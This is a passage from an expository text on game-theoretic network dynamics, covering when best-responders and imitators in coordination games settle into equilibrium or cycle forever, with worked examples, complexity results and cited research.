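The same reasoning extends beyond two actions. In *Insights into the Structured Coordination Game with Neutral Options through Simulation*, McAlister and Fefferman (2024) let players choose among many equally good options, each worth one point per matching neighbour. On random networks, 614,666 of 619,129 runs with simultaneous best response ended in equilibrium and 3,330 in a two-cycle. No run produced a longer cycle, and McAlister and Fefferman conjecture that none exists when every best response is unique. A version of the two-step energy proves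 this conjecture. The number of matches between each player's current option and the neighbours' previous ones never falls, and it stays the same only if every player returns to the option of two steps before. With random tie-breaking, some runs looked like four-cycles for a while, because a tie sent play at random to one of two states that both led back to the same state.

### How long it takes

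With thresholds set halfway between whole numbers, E falls by at least 1/2 at each step before the final equilibrium or cycle. The doubled network has 2n players and 2m links, so the counting used for one-at-a-time play gives at most

6m − 2n steps.

A network of n players has at most n(n − 1)/2 links, so the limit is below 3n². Adam and colleagues prove a bound proportional to n² and note that a similar bound was already known for cellular automata. If the number of neighbours per player is capped, the limit grows only in proportion to n.

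For trees and rings with an even number of players, they reduce the limit to n steps. On a ring, every player has at least one action that, once taken, they repeat at every second step whatever the others do. Suppose a player and both neighbours each choose A whenever at least one of their own neighbours has it. If the player is on A now, both neighbours will be on A at the next step, so the player will be on A at the step after that. Each player can therefore change at most once if we look only at every second step. On a tree, the limit is twice the number of players on the smaller side, so a star, where all the other players are linked only to the one in the centre, takes at most two steps.

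*Convergence in (Social) Influence Networks* (Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer, 2013) constructs networks on which simultaneous majority updating takes almost n² steps. This disproves a conjecture by Adam and colleagues that n steps are enough on every bipartite network, which would have meant that 2n are enough on any network. According to *Convergence Properties of Dynamic Processes on Graphs* (2024), a thesis, the gap between this construction and the general upper bound is smaller than a logarithm of n, so the bound can hardly be improved.

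The bound on settling time has been improved for particular kinds of network. Kaaser and colleagues noticed that players with the same neighbours behave so similarly that one or two of them can stand in for the whole set. Merging them gives a smaller network whose slowest run takes at least as long as the slowest run on the original, so a bound for the smaller network also holds for the original. If players are divided into r groups of nearly equal size and each is linked to everyone outside their own group, the bound is of order r² instead of n². On a tree where each player has d branches below them, it is of order n/d. In a group where everyone is linked to everyone else, majority updating takes a single step.

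Play can take much longer to settle when links are weighted. *A General Stabilization Bound for Influence Propagation in Graphs* (2020) notes that both majority and minority updating can take exponentially many steps when weights may be arbitrarily large. The two-step limit on cycles still holds, but play on such networks may take too long to settle for anyone to observe the outcome.

### What an observer can predict

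Someone who knows the network, the thresholds and the starting state can find the outcome by simulating play. On an unweighted network this takes at most about 3n² rounds, and each round only requires counting neighbours. Prediction becomes difficult when the starting state is unknown or when it must cover all possible starting states.

Adam and colleagues prove that counting the equilibria, the two-cycles, or both together is #P-complete. A fast method for any of these problems would give fast methods for many other counting problems that people have long failed to solve. The problems remain this hard even on bipartite networks where all players have the same threshold. An analyst therefore has no general way to list every possible outcome and assign each its share of the starting states. The analyst can still simulate play from randomly chosen starting states, but may miss outcomes that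 few starting states lead to.

Working out which states could have come before a given one is also hard. In a row of three players, both end players copy the middle one, so a state in which the ends differ can only be a starting state. On a general network, deciding whether any earlier state could have led to a given one is NP-complete, so an observer who knows all the links and thresholds may still be unable to tell whether a round of best responses could have produced the current state. Counting the possible earlier states is #P-complete, even if at least one is known to exist.

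The longest possible delay is also hard to find. Kaaser and colleagues show that deciding whether some starting state takes at least k rounds is NP-complete, even under the plain majority rule. They prove this by building a network that works like a logical circuit. Groups of players represent true and false statements, and a change of opinion travels up through all the layers only if the statements satisfy a given formula.

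In *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-complete*, Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues (2019) study networks with one-way links in which everyone adopts the majority opinion of those who influence them. Even when the starting opinions are known, deciding whether opinions ever settle is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Simulation still works in principle, but it may have to run through an enormous number of states before one repeats.

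### Groups chosen at random

Two-cycles depend on precise timing. Suppose each of the two mismatched players revises with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of the other. With probability 1/4 both move and swap actions, with probability 1/4 neither moves, and with probability 1/2 exactly one moves and they match, so matching takes two steps on average. If each revises with probability 0.99, exactly one moves only about 2% of the time, and matching takes about 50 steps on average.

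Larger networks reach equilibrium for the same reason. From any state, some sequence of at most 3m − n switches by single players leads to an equilibrium. If each player revises independently with probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, the chance that a particular player moves alone is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is tiny in a large network but always positive and constant over time. Every stretch of 3m − n steps therefore has at least some fixed positive chance of containing such a sequence, so over unlimited time one occurs with probability one. This is the partly simultaneous case of the theorem by Ramazi and colleagues.

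Counting only the times when a player moves alone usually overstates how long play takes to settle. If several players move at once and no two of them are linked, their effects on Φ add up, so Φ falls by as much as if they had moved one after another. An organiser who can keep linked players from revising at the same time therefore doesn't need randomness. On a bipartite network, the organiser can do this by letting the two sides take turns.

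Randomly varying the size of the group doesn't help if certain neighbours always move together. If the two players in the first example always do so, it makes no difference whether they move at fixed or random times. The argument works when every player has some chance of moving when none of their neighbours do.

### Groups chosen to prevent agreement

Suppose three players are all linked to one another, and each prefers A if at least one neighbour plays A, and B otherwise. They settle if they move one at a time. They also settle if they all move together, since (A, B, B) leads to (B, A, A) and then to (A, A, A). But an opponent who chooses which players move at each step can keep them from settling. From (A, B, B), the opponent first picks players 1 and 2. Player 1 sees no neighbour on A and moves to B, while player 2 sees player 1 on A and moves to A, which gives (B, A, B). Players 2 and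 3 move next, which gives (B, B, A), and then players 3 and 1 move, which returns play to (A, B, B). This cycle can repeat forever, with exactly one player on A after each step, and each player moves twice in every three steps.

Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, prove that such an order exists very generally. At each step, a schedule selects any group of players, who all react at once to what they can see. A schedule is fair if it is persistent. The theorem has two conditions on how players react:

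- A player's choice does not depend on that player's own past or present actions.
- A player's choice depends only on the last k states, for some fixed k, though it may also depend on the date.

If play can settle in two or more states, then for some starting history and some fair schedule it never settles. Coordination games on networks always have at least two such states, all A and all B. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (2009) states the general consequence that best response can go on forever in any game with two or more pure Nash equilibria.

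In their proof, Jaggard and colleagues call a history committed if every fair schedule from that point on leads to the same final state. If play always settled, every fair schedule would eventually reach a committed history. But they show that uncommitted histories exist, and that from any of them the opponent can let any chosen player move and still reach another uncommitted history. By cycling through the players this way, the opponent gives everyone infinitely many moves and never lets the outcome become certain. Researchers in distributed computing use the same kind of argument to show that computers cannot always reach agreement if one of them may fail.

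Jaggard and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Ramazi and colleagues because the two papers use different rules for choosing which players move at each step. In both settings, several players may move at once and everyone gets infinitely many turns. An opponent who chooses the order can keep passing A around the triangle forever. Under random selection, if each player moves with probability 1/2, that order continues at each step with probability only 1/8, so the chance that it continues forever is zero. The order therefore shows that play need not converge under every fair schedule, but it does not rule out convergence with probability one.

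The opponent must also be able to choose groups of players to move at once. If only one player may move at a time, coordinators with two-way links settle whatever the order, even though the two consensus states still exist.

The condition on players' own actions also matters, and the usual rule for ties, that players keep their current action, violates it. Suppose the three linked players follow this rule and otherwise choose the action most of their neighbours have. If two are on A and one is on B, each A-player has one neighbour on each action and stays on A. The B-player has two neighbours on A and switches to A at their next turn. The same happens with the actions reversed, so the three always end up on the same action, whichever groups the opponent chooses.

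Checking whether a given system settles under every schedule is generally impractical. Jaggard and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, and that players who each know only their own rule would have to exchange an exponential amount of information to solve it.

### Switching costs

People often stay with an application because moving is a nuisance. If a switch costs c, a player on B moves to A only if the gain K(a − θ) exceeds c, and a player on A leaves only if the loss from staying does. The player therefore has two thresholds,

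up: θ + c/K, and down: θ − c/K.

Players switch from B to A only if the number of their neighbours playing A is above the upper threshold, and from A to B only if it is below the lower threshold. Otherwise, they keep their current action.

A switching cost can stop two mismatched players in a stag hunt from repeatedly swapping actions. The hare hunter would gain 1 by switching and the stag hunter would gain 2. If the cost is below 1, both still switch and the cycle continues. From 1 up to just under 2, only the stag hunter switches, and both end on hare. At 2 or more, neither switches, and they stay mismatched with a combined payoff of 3, compared with 4 if both hunt hare and 8 if both hunt stag.

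*Bifurcations in Boolean Networks* (Kuhlman, Mortveit and colleagues, 2011) studies players with separate up and down thresholds, including those whose down threshold is higher. Players of this kind need fewer companions to start an action than to continue it. The paper takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people start to cross the street against the lights, then return to the kerb when too few others follow.

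Kuhlman and colleagues prove that if everyone moves at once, play can end only in an equilibrium or a two-cycle, whatever the two thresholds are. They adapt a proof by Goles and Olivos that had been available only in French, and include an English version. The two-step energy gives the result directly, because having two thresholds is the same as having a link to oneself whose weight is the up threshold minus the down threshold. This weight is positive for players with a switching cost and negative for restless ones. A switching cost c also makes a two-cycle harder to sustain, because each alternating player's out-of-step neighbours must outnumber the in-step ones by more than 2c/K.

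One-at-a-time updating in a fixed rotation gives a different result. If the down threshold is no higher than the up threshold, play always reaches an equilibrium. The earlier proof still works, since any number between the two thresholds can serve as θᵢ in Φ. But a gap of a single neighbour in the other direction is enough to allow long cycles. (Kuhlman and colleagues count a player's own action too, so in their notation the critical gap is 2.)

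Their example is a ring of n players who join A if at least one neighbour has it, but leave unless both do. With four players who take turns in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the states after successive full rounds are

(B, B, A, B), (B, A, B, B), (A, B, B, A), (B, B, A, B).

The cycle takes three rounds, and on a ring of n players it takes n − 1. A player who never leaves B can join two such rings without changing either ring's cycle, and the combined cycle is as long as the least common multiple of their lengths. Joining rings of four and six in this way makes a network of 11 players that repeats only every 15 rounds. Taking turns can therefore give restless players much longer cycles than moving together, which would limit the same 11 players to cycles of at most two steps.

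## Imitating the highest earner

Best-responders with coordination payoffs always settle if they take turns and all links run both ways. Imitators with the same payoffs may switch forever, whatever the order of turns. A best-responder reacts to its neighbours' actions, which its own switch does not change, but an imitator compares its neighbours' incomes, which its own switch does change.

### A player caught between two neighbours

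Five players form the path 1–2–3–4–5. Players 1 and 2 play A, players 4 and 5 play B, and player 3 may start on either action. Their payoffs are:

| Player | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

In every row R > T and P > S, so all five have coordination payoffs. When player 3 is on B, player 2, who plays A, earns 3 + 2 = 5, and player 4, who plays B, earns 1 + 1 = 2. Player 3 earns 1, so it copies player 2 and switches to A. Player 2 then earns 6, but player 4 earns 9, because player 4 gets 8 from a neighbour on A and 1 from a neighbour on B. At its next turn player 3 copies player 4 and returns to B. Player 4 again earns 2, so player 3 will copy A again at the following turn.

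The other four never switch actions. Players 2 and 4 each have a neighbour who plays the same action as they do and earns 100, and players 1 and 5 have only one neighbour, who plays as they do. So it makes no difference whether the players update in turn, all together or in a random order. Everyone playing A would be an equilibrium, but play can't reach it.

Player 3 gains nothing from switching, since either action brings an income of 1. Both states are Nash equilibria, so best-responders who keep their current action in a tie would stay in either one, but the imitators move back and forth between them.

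The cause is player 4's payoff table. Player 4 does better by matching a neighbour's action (9 against 8 when the neighbour plays A, 1 against 0 when the neighbour plays B). But when player 4 plays B, it earns 8 from a neighbour on A and only 1 from a neighbour on B, so player 3's switch to B lowers player 4's earnings and makes B less attractive to imitate. If player 4's T were 5 or less instead of 8, player 4 would earn at most 6 when player 3 is on A. That is no more than player 2 earns, so player 3 would stay on A.

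Player 3's own payoffs hardly matter here. Sakhaei and colleagues point out more generally that an imitator's reactions depend on other players' payoff tables, so one cannot tell from a player's own table whether that player will behave like a coordinator.

### When the copied player gains

A player has opponent-coordinating payoffs when

R > S and P > T.

A player's payoffs are opponent-coordinating if each action pays the player more when the other player takes it too, that is, if R > S and P > T. These inequalities compare payoffs within a row of the two-player table, while the coordination inequalities compare them within a column. Hasheminejad and Ramazi treat the two conditions separately, and neither implies the other. The stag hunt with T = 3 and P = 2 satisfies only the coordination inequalities, but it satisfies both conditions if T is lowered to 1. With R = 1, S = 0, T = 2 and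 P = 3, the payoffs are opponent-coordinating, but B is always the better action. In the five-player path, only player 4's payoffs are not opponent-coordinating.

If everyone has opponent-coordinating payoffs, imitators who move one at a time on a network of two-way links always stop switching. Suppose player i switches to copy player k, who earns M, the highest income among i and i's neighbours. The switch affects incomes as follows.

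- Neighbours who already play k's action, including k, earn more.
- Neighbours who play the action that i has left earn less.
- Player i may earn more or less.
- Everyone else earns what they did before.

Every player whose income can fall was earning less than M, because if one of them had been earning M, both actions would have tied for the highest income and i would not have switched. The switch also raises k's income above M. No income of M or more has fallen and at least one has risen, so when all players' incomes are listed from highest to lowest, the first entry that changes is higher than before. This is called a lexicographic rise because the lists are compared at the first place where they differ, like words in a dictionary.

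The list rises at every switch, so switching must end for the same reason as with Φ. If the activation sequence is persistent, switching ends in an equilibrium.

Changing player 4's T from 8 to 0 makes everyone in the path opponent-coordinating. When player 3 is on B, the incomes in descending order are 100, 100, 5, 2, 1. When player 3 copies A, they become 100, 100, 6, 1, 1. The fourth entry falls but the third rises, and player 3 then stays on A. With T = 8, the list alternates between 100, 100, 5, 2, 1 and 100, 100, 9, 6, 1. It falls on the way back because player 4 loses income when copied.

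When payoffs are whole numbers, the list can be turned into an ordinary potential function. With n players, the sum

Σ n^(uᵢ)

rises at every switch. The term for k becomes at least n times as large, which outweighs anything the poorer players can lose. Unlike the potential for best response, this one gives no useful limit on the number of switches.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof never uses R > T or P > S, so the result does not require coordination payoffs. Links may be weighted, and the two players on a link may weight it differently. But everyone who affects a player's income must also be able to see that income. With one-way links, i might copy k even though i does not affect k's income, and k would then gain nothing from being copied. Players who do affect k's income could also abandon k's action without seeing how much k earned.

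Ties cause less trouble than they do under best response, where a player who breaks them at random may keep switching forever. Suppose imitators move one at a time and one of them switches in a tie. Someone who earned exactly M may earn less as a result, but k's payoff rises above M, and that increase comes earlier in the list, so the list still rises.

Sakhaei and colleagues' condition allows R = S and P = T. In those cases the copied player may gain nothing, so the list need not rise. Play still stops if players keep their current action when there is a tie. Suppose play never stopped, and let M be the highest income whose earners are copied infinitely often. After some point, nobody copies anyone who earns more than M. If player i then copies a player k who earns M, neither k nor any neighbour who shares k's action has a reason to switch. Player k therefore keeps earning at least M, and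 i never switches again. Each time someone copies a player who earns M, one more player's action is permanently fixed, so this can happen only finitely often, which contradicts the choice of M.

Riehl and colleagues also use the condition to show that imitation is a monotone rule. If some B-players move to A, no A-player's income falls and no B-player's income rises, so an imitator whose highest-earning neighbour plays A will still find the highest earner on A. Monotone rules lead to an equilibrium with probability one under random turns. The sorted list gives a stronger result because it rules out endless switching under every persistent order, which monotonicity alone cannot do, as the three players in a one-way ring showed.

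The two arguments also differ when there are three actions. Sakhaei and colleagues give an example in which imitation is no longer monotone, because a player of the third action can become the highest earner as that action spreads. The list of incomes still rises if every action pays most against itself, because the copied player gains as before.

### Moving together

Opponent-coordinating imitators also settle if several of them move at once. Let M now be the highest income that anyone copies in a given step. A player who earns M or more does not switch, because that would mean copying someone who earns even more. None of that player's neighbours abandons the action they share either, because that would also mean copying someone who earns more than M. So no income of M or more falls, and a copied player who earned M gains at least one matching neighbour, which means the list rises again.

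The result holds whichever groups of players move together, even if an opponent chooses the groups. Under best response, two linked players who start on different actions swap forever if they always move together. Two imitators cannot both copy each other, because they cannot both be the higher earner. The theorem of Jaggard and colleagues on fair schedules under which play never settles does not apply to imitators, because it requires choices that do not depend on a player's own action. An imitator compares its neighbours' incomes with its own income, which depends partly on its own action.

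Play can settle without all players choosing the same action. Griffin, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2019), in *Consensus and Information Cascades in Game-Theoretic Imitation Dynamics*, model imitation in discrete time on arbitrary networks. They give a condition under which players converge to consensus and discuss two conjectures about convergence in general.

### Counting one's own earnings

These proofs assume that imitators compare their neighbours' incomes with their own, which they do not do under the formula in Hasheminejad and Ramazi.

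Suppose a player earns 1 from each neighbour who chooses the same action and 0 from each neighbour who doesn't. A player on A has four neighbours. Three are on A and have no other links. The fourth is on B and has two further neighbours, also on B, who have no other links. The player earns 3 and the B-neighbour earns 2. An imitator who includes their own earnings in the comparison stays on A, but one who looks only at neighbours copies B, earns 1 instead of 3, and leaves the three A-neighbours with 0. The sorted list of earnings then falls from 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 to 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

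The sorted-list proof therefore does not cover imitators who ignore their own earnings. With opponent-coordinating payoffs, their rule is still monotone, so they reach an equilibrium with probability one when they take turns at random. They may never settle if they move simultaneously. For example, two players who are linked only to each other and start on different actions will copy each other and swap actions forever. In the five-player path, both versions of the rule give the same result because player 3 never earns the most.

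### Imitators compared with best-responders

Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2022), in *The lower convergence tendency of imitators compared to best responders*, proved that opponent-coordinating imitators reach an equilibrium in finite time on every network. They concluded that neither a varied population nor an unusual network is enough to keep imitators from settling without some other factor, such as players who are not opponent-coordinating. The five-player path fits this conclusion, since changing one number in player 4's table stops the switching.

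They also show that large classes of networks with players who fail the condition never reach an equilibrium, even if all players have the same payoffs. By contrast, best-responders with identical payoffs reach an equilibrium on every network in any two-action game.

Imitators can keep switching forever where best-responders would settle, even with only three players who are all neighbours of one another. Suppose each has R = 4, S = 3, T = 5 and P = 0, which makes them anticoordinators. If one is on A and two are on B, the A-player earns 6 and the B-players earn 5 each, so the next B-player to move copies A. Now the two A-players earn 7 each and the remaining B-player earns 10, so the next A-player to move copies B. The number of A-players alternates between one and two forever, whatever the order of turns. Best-responders would stop once two were on A and one was on B, because an A-player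 who switched to B would drop from 7 to 5. An imitator on A switches anyway because its neighbour on B earns 10.

If the three imitators move simultaneously, play settles after one step. Starting from one A-player, they all end up playing A and earn 8 each, and starting from two, they all end up playing B and earn nothing. Neither outcome is a Nash equilibrium, but the players stay there because nobody is playing a different action to copy. Simultaneous moves therefore end a cycle here, whereas they created cycles among best-responders.

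If all players have the same coordination payoffs, any cycle under imitation must involve at least two players who keep switching, unlike the path, where only player 3 does. Suppose only one player switches. When that player moves from B to A, each neighbour playing A gains R − S and each neighbour playing B gains T − P. The player would move back only if the B-neighbours gained more than the A-neighbours, which requires T − P > R − S, or T + S > R + P. This is impossible because R > T and P > S. In the path, player 2 gains 1 and player 4 gains 7, which is possible only because their payoff tables differ.

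Comparing the two guarantees for one-at-a-time play also supports the 2022 paper's title. Adding R > S and P > T gives K > 0, where K = R − T + P − S is the quantity from the threshold rule. Best-responders with positive K have a potential function even if some of them are stubborn. So whenever these inequalities guarantee that imitators will settle, best-responders with the same payoffs will settle too. The converse fails in the five-player path. When players move simultaneously, however, opponent-coordinating imitators settle but best-responders with the same payoffs may not.

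### Stopping where someone could earn more

An imitator can keep playing an action that is not a best response. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are linked in a row and play A, and player 3 is also linked to players 4 and 5, who are linked to each other and play B. Every player has payoffs R = 2, P = 3 and S = T = 0, which satisfy both the coordination and the opponent-coordinating inequalities.

Player 2 has two matching neighbours and earns 4. Players 1 and 3 earn 2 each, and players 4 and 5 earn 3 each. Player 3 keeps A because the highest earner it sees, player 2, plays A. Players 4 and 5 keep B because the only A player they see, player 3, earns less than they do. No player switches, even though player 3 would earn 6 instead of 2 by playing B.

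Player 3's mistake comes from copying someone in a different position. Player 2's income reflects having two neighbours on A, while player 3 has only one. In player 3's position, a best-responder would move to B at once, as would a rational imitator looking at player 4. Under the rule, however, player 3 copies player 2, the highest earner.

A state can therefore be a Nash equilibrium without being an imitation equilibrium, and vice versa. The two states of the five-player path are Nash equilibria in which an imitator would switch actions. In the present example, no imitator would switch, even though the state is not a Nash equilibrium.

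### Populations without a network

Researchers had reported endless, even chaotic, fluctuations among imitators on networks. Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, asked whether the same can happen in a well-mixed population, where everyone plays with everyone. At each step, one player, chosen at random, copies the highest earner in the population. Fu and Ramazi proved that play almost surely either reaches an equilibrium or enters a fluctuation set, a group of states that it never leaves but keeps moving among.

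Fu and Ramazi's example has 100 players in groups of 13, 18, 5 and 64, each with its own payoff table. Three of the groups consist of anticoordinators and one of coordinators. Fu and Ramazi call the actions cooperation and defection, here A and B. At the start, 35 players choose A. Play reached an equilibrium at step 59 with one order of moves, but with others the number of A-players kept fluctuating between 37 and 63. In a run of 100,000 steps, it was 37 or 38 most of the time.

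This follows from the payoff tables. If n people play A, an A-player from the group of 64 earns 95.635 − 1.25n, and a B-player from the group of five earns 12.16 + 0.976n. When n is near 37, these are the two top earners, provided there is at least one of each. At n = 37 the A-player earns 49.4 and the B-player 48.3, so someone on B copies A. At n = 38 the figures are 48.1 and 49.2, so someone on A copies B. This continues until the last B-player in the group of five happens to copy A. The highest B-income then disappears, and n can climb, sometimes as far as 63, before it falls again.

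The three identical anticoordinators also form a well-mixed population, so play can fluctuate even when players don't differ in their payoffs. But when all players are identical, the number of A-players only alternates between two neighbouring values. The much wider swings are possible with different groups because the players who earn the most may themselves change action.

According to Fu and Ramazi, a population always reaches an equilibrium if its members either all have coordination payoffs or all have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, even when the payoffs differ from person to person. They attribute the fluctuations to anticoordinators, who earn most when they differ from the majority. This explanation applies only to well-mixed populations, since the five-player path never settles even though it contains no anticoordinators.

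Linking every pair of those five players removes the problem. If player 3 starts on A, player 1 matches two others and earns 200, while player 5 matches one and earns 100, so everyone copies A. If player 3 starts on B, the earnings are reversed and everyone copies B. In this well-mixed version all five players see the same top earner, whereas on the path player 3 cannot see the players who earn 100 and has to choose between two neighbours whose earnings depend on player 3's own action.

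Split equilibria are fragile in such a population. Everyone sees the same highest income, so both actions can survive only if an A-player and a B-player tie for it, and one player's switch will usually break the tie. Fu and Ramazi prove that when players have different payoff tables, almost all equilibria other than the two consensus states are unstable.

### Copying in proportion to the difference

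Under proportional imitation, a player looks at one random neighbour instead of finding the highest earner. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* gives the probability that player i copies neighbour j as

(uⱼ − uᵢ)/φ if uⱼ > uᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

where φ is a constant large enough to keep the probability at or below 1.

In a very large well-mixed population, the random choices average out. Let x be the share of people on A. An A-player meets a B-player at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and the net flow towards A is proportional to the difference between their incomes. With identical coordination payoffs this gives

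dx/dt = K x(1 − x)(x − q),

up to the choice of time unit, where q = (P − S)/K is the threshold share. This is the replicator equation, which biologists first used to describe how types with more offspring spread. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* credits Schlag (1998) with the link between the equation and proportional imitation. In the stag hunt, q is 2/3. If 70% of people start on A, the share grows towards 100%, and if 60% do, it shrinks towards zero. Best response and copying the highest earner have the same dividing line in this population, because all A-players earn the same and all B-players earn the same. The rules produce different outcomes once incomes depend on a player's position.

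In *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (Como, Fagnani and Zino, 2021), the income from an action depends on the shares of actions in the whole population and is the same in every community. The network determines how often members of different communities meet and compare incomes, so people can learn mainly from their own community. The results cover proportional imitation and many other rules under which people are more likely to move to a better-paying action than away from it. If the game has a potential and the community network is connected and undirected, play converges to the Nash equilibria of the game or of smaller games in which some actions are unavailable.

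The smaller games matter because imitators cannot bring back an action that nobody uses. A population may therefore stay in a state where all the actions in use give the same payoff, even though an unused action would give a higher one. With coordination payoffs, both consensus states are Nash equilibria anyway, so the overall share playing A can only approach 0, q or 1.

In other games, imitation can lead to a state that is not an equilibrium. *Evolutionary network games* (2014) studies the best-shot game, in which one contributor among a player and their neighbours is enough, so someone who free-rides beside a contributor always earns more than the contributor. Imitation therefore sometimes turns contributors into free-riders, but never the reverse. In an approximation that averages over the network, proportional imitation leads to a population with no contributors, unless everyone contributes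 at the start. Any one person would then gain by contributing, but has no contributor to imitate.

Opponent-coordinating payoffs guarantee that play settles when players copy the highest earner. Under proportional imitation, this guarantee also fails if players play only with their neighbours. If player 4 on the earlier five-player path instead has payoffs R = 9, S = 0, T = 0 and P = 2, all five players are opponent-coordinating. If player 3 copies the highest earner, player 3 settles on A, because player 2 earns 6 and player 4 earns 2.

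A proportional imitator in that position never settles. On A, player 3 earns 1 and will sometimes look at player 4, who earns 2, and copy B. On B, player 3 still earns 1 and will sometimes look at player 2, who now earns 5, and copy A. The other players never switch, because none has a higher-earning neighbour on the other action. The income gap is 1 when player 3 is on A and 4 when player 3 is on B, so player 3 moves from B to A four times as readily as from A to B and spends four-fifths of the time on A in the long run.

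The sorted list fails here because player 3 can copy player 4 and thereby lower the income of a richer neighbour, player 2. Proportional imitators settle only if every link between an A-player and a B-player joins two people who earn the same. If one of them earns more, the other will sooner or later copy. The earlier group, in which player 3 stayed on A with an income of 2 beside two B-players earning 3 each, would therefore change under proportional imitation.

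## Best-responders and imitators in one network

When players update one at a time, play always settles if they are all best-responders with coordination payoffs, or all imitators with opponent-coordinating payoffs. If a network contains both kinds of player, play may never settle, even when everyone's payoffs satisfy both sets of inequalities and every link runs both ways. If players take turns at random, play still reaches an equilibrium with probability one.

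### Five players who never settle

In a network of five players, every pair is linked except players 1 and 3 and players 4 and 5. Each player earns a fixed amount from each neighbour who plays the same action and 1 less from each neighbour who plays the other action.

| Player | Rule | Neighbours | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best response | 2, 4, 5 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | imitation | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 5 |
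| 3 | imitation | 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | best response | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | best response | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each best-responder has three neighbours and follows the majority. Player 1 always earns at least 30, player 2 earns between 20 and 24, and nobody else earns more than 3. Player 2 therefore always copies player 1, and player 3 always copies player 2.

Suppose player 1 starts on B, the others start on A, and turns go in the order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5.

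| Turn | State afterwards | Φ | Incomes, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B, A, A, A, A | 1.5 | 30, 23, 3, 2, 2 |
| 2 copies 1 | B, B, A, A, A | 2.5 | 31, 21, 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 copies 2 | B, B, B, A, A | 3 | 31, 22, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 joins 4 and 5 | A, B, B, A, A | 2.5 | 32, 21, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 joins 2 and 3 | A, B, B, B, A | 2 | 31, 22, 2, 2, 1 |
| 5 joins 2 and 3 | A, B, B, B, B | 1.5 | 30, 23, 3, 2, 2 |

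The last state is the first with A and B exchanged, so five more turns bring back the starting state. Play repeats this cycle forever, and every player switches each time they have a turn.

Neither of the earlier proofs works when a network contains both best-responders and imitators. Player 2 leaves A although three of its four neighbours play it, and this raises Φ because the switch goes against player 2's own threshold. Players 4 and 5 leave A although their richest neighbour, player 1, plays it, and this lowers the top entry in the list of incomes. No other potential function could work either, as with the one-way copying ring.

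Imitators alone could not produce this cycle. Here they copy only players richer than themselves, so a chain of copying always runs from richer to poorer players and cannot form a loop. Best-responders weigh rich and poor neighbours equally, so the richest player can follow players 4 and 5, who follow players 2 and 3. The five players therefore behave much like that ring, although all their links run both ways.

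Rational imitators don't cause this problem. A rational imitator switches only when doing so raises its own payoff, so with coordination payoffs each of its switches lowers Φ, just as a best-responder's does. Any mixture of best-responders and rational imitators therefore settles under every persistent one-at-a-time order. A rational imitator also copies only the highest earner it can see, so the argument based on the sorted list of incomes applies to any mixture of rational and ordinary imitators with opponent-coordinating payoffs. If players 2 and 3 in the example were rational imitators, player 2 would stay with A at the first turn, and player 1 would soon join the others there.

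### Monotone rules

Sakhaei and colleagues don't use potential functions and require only that the revision rules be monotone. With two actions, this means that a player who would choose A would still choose A if some players, possibly including that player, switched from B to A. The same holds with A and B swapped.

If a best-responder with coordination payoffs chooses A, it will still choose A when more of its neighbours play A, because the number of neighbours on A moves further above its threshold. Other players' payoffs don't affect its choice.

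As the previous section explained, imitation is monotone if everyone's payoffs are opponent-coordinating. The best-responders' payoffs must be opponent-coordinating too, because imitators may copy them. If players 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the previous section's five-player path best-respond instead of imitating, they still keep their actions, and player 3 still switches forever, even under random turns. This happens because player 4's payoffs are not opponent-coordinating.

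A rational imitator makes both comparisons. If it is on B and would switch to A, then the highest earner it sees is on A, and A would pay it more. Both facts remain true as A spreads. If it is on A and would stay, then either the highest earner it sees is on A or B would not pay it more, and whichever is true remains true as A spreads. So when every player's payoffs satisfy both sets of inequalities, all three rules are monotone, in any mixture.

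The tie-breaking rule must also be monotone. Keeping the current action, always choosing A and copying a particular neighbour all qualify, but choosing the opposite of a particular neighbour's action does not.

A monotone rule need not involve payoffs. In one of Sakhaei and colleagues' simulations, 200 players scattered over a plane chose among four options by copying whoever was nearest. Play settled into clusters, and all four options survived. Under their definition of a monotone rule for more than two options, when the state changes, a player's choice must either stay the same or move to an option that somebody has newly taken.

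### An order of turns that always works

Sakhaei and colleagues construct a single finite order of turns that brings any such population to an equilibrium, whatever its starting state. For three players the order is

1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1.

The sequence of turns has one block per player. In player j's block, player j gets a turn, followed by j − 1 passes through players j − 1, j − 2, …, 1. The first block is therefore just player 1, the second is players 2, 1, and the third is players 3, 2, 1, 2, 1.

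The proof is an induction. The claim is that after block j, none of the players 1 to j wants to switch.

If player 1 switches to B, the only change is one more B-player. Player 1's rule is monotone and chose B before the switch, so it still chooses B afterward.

Now suppose players 1 to j are content and player j + 1 gets a turn. If player j + 1 keeps its action, all j + 1 players are content. If it switches to B, only those of the first j players who are on A can now want to switch, because all j were content before. Each further move to B never makes B less attractive, so none of the first j players can want to move to A. In each pass through these players, either at least one moves to B or nobody moves. There can be at most j moves, so j passes are enough. Player j + 1 remains content throughout, because B has only gained players since its own switch. If player j + 1 switches to A instead,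 the same argument applies with the actions exchanged.

After the last block all players are content, which means that the state is an equilibrium.

Random turns therefore settle the population with probability one, because any finite order of turns, including this one, eventually appears among them.

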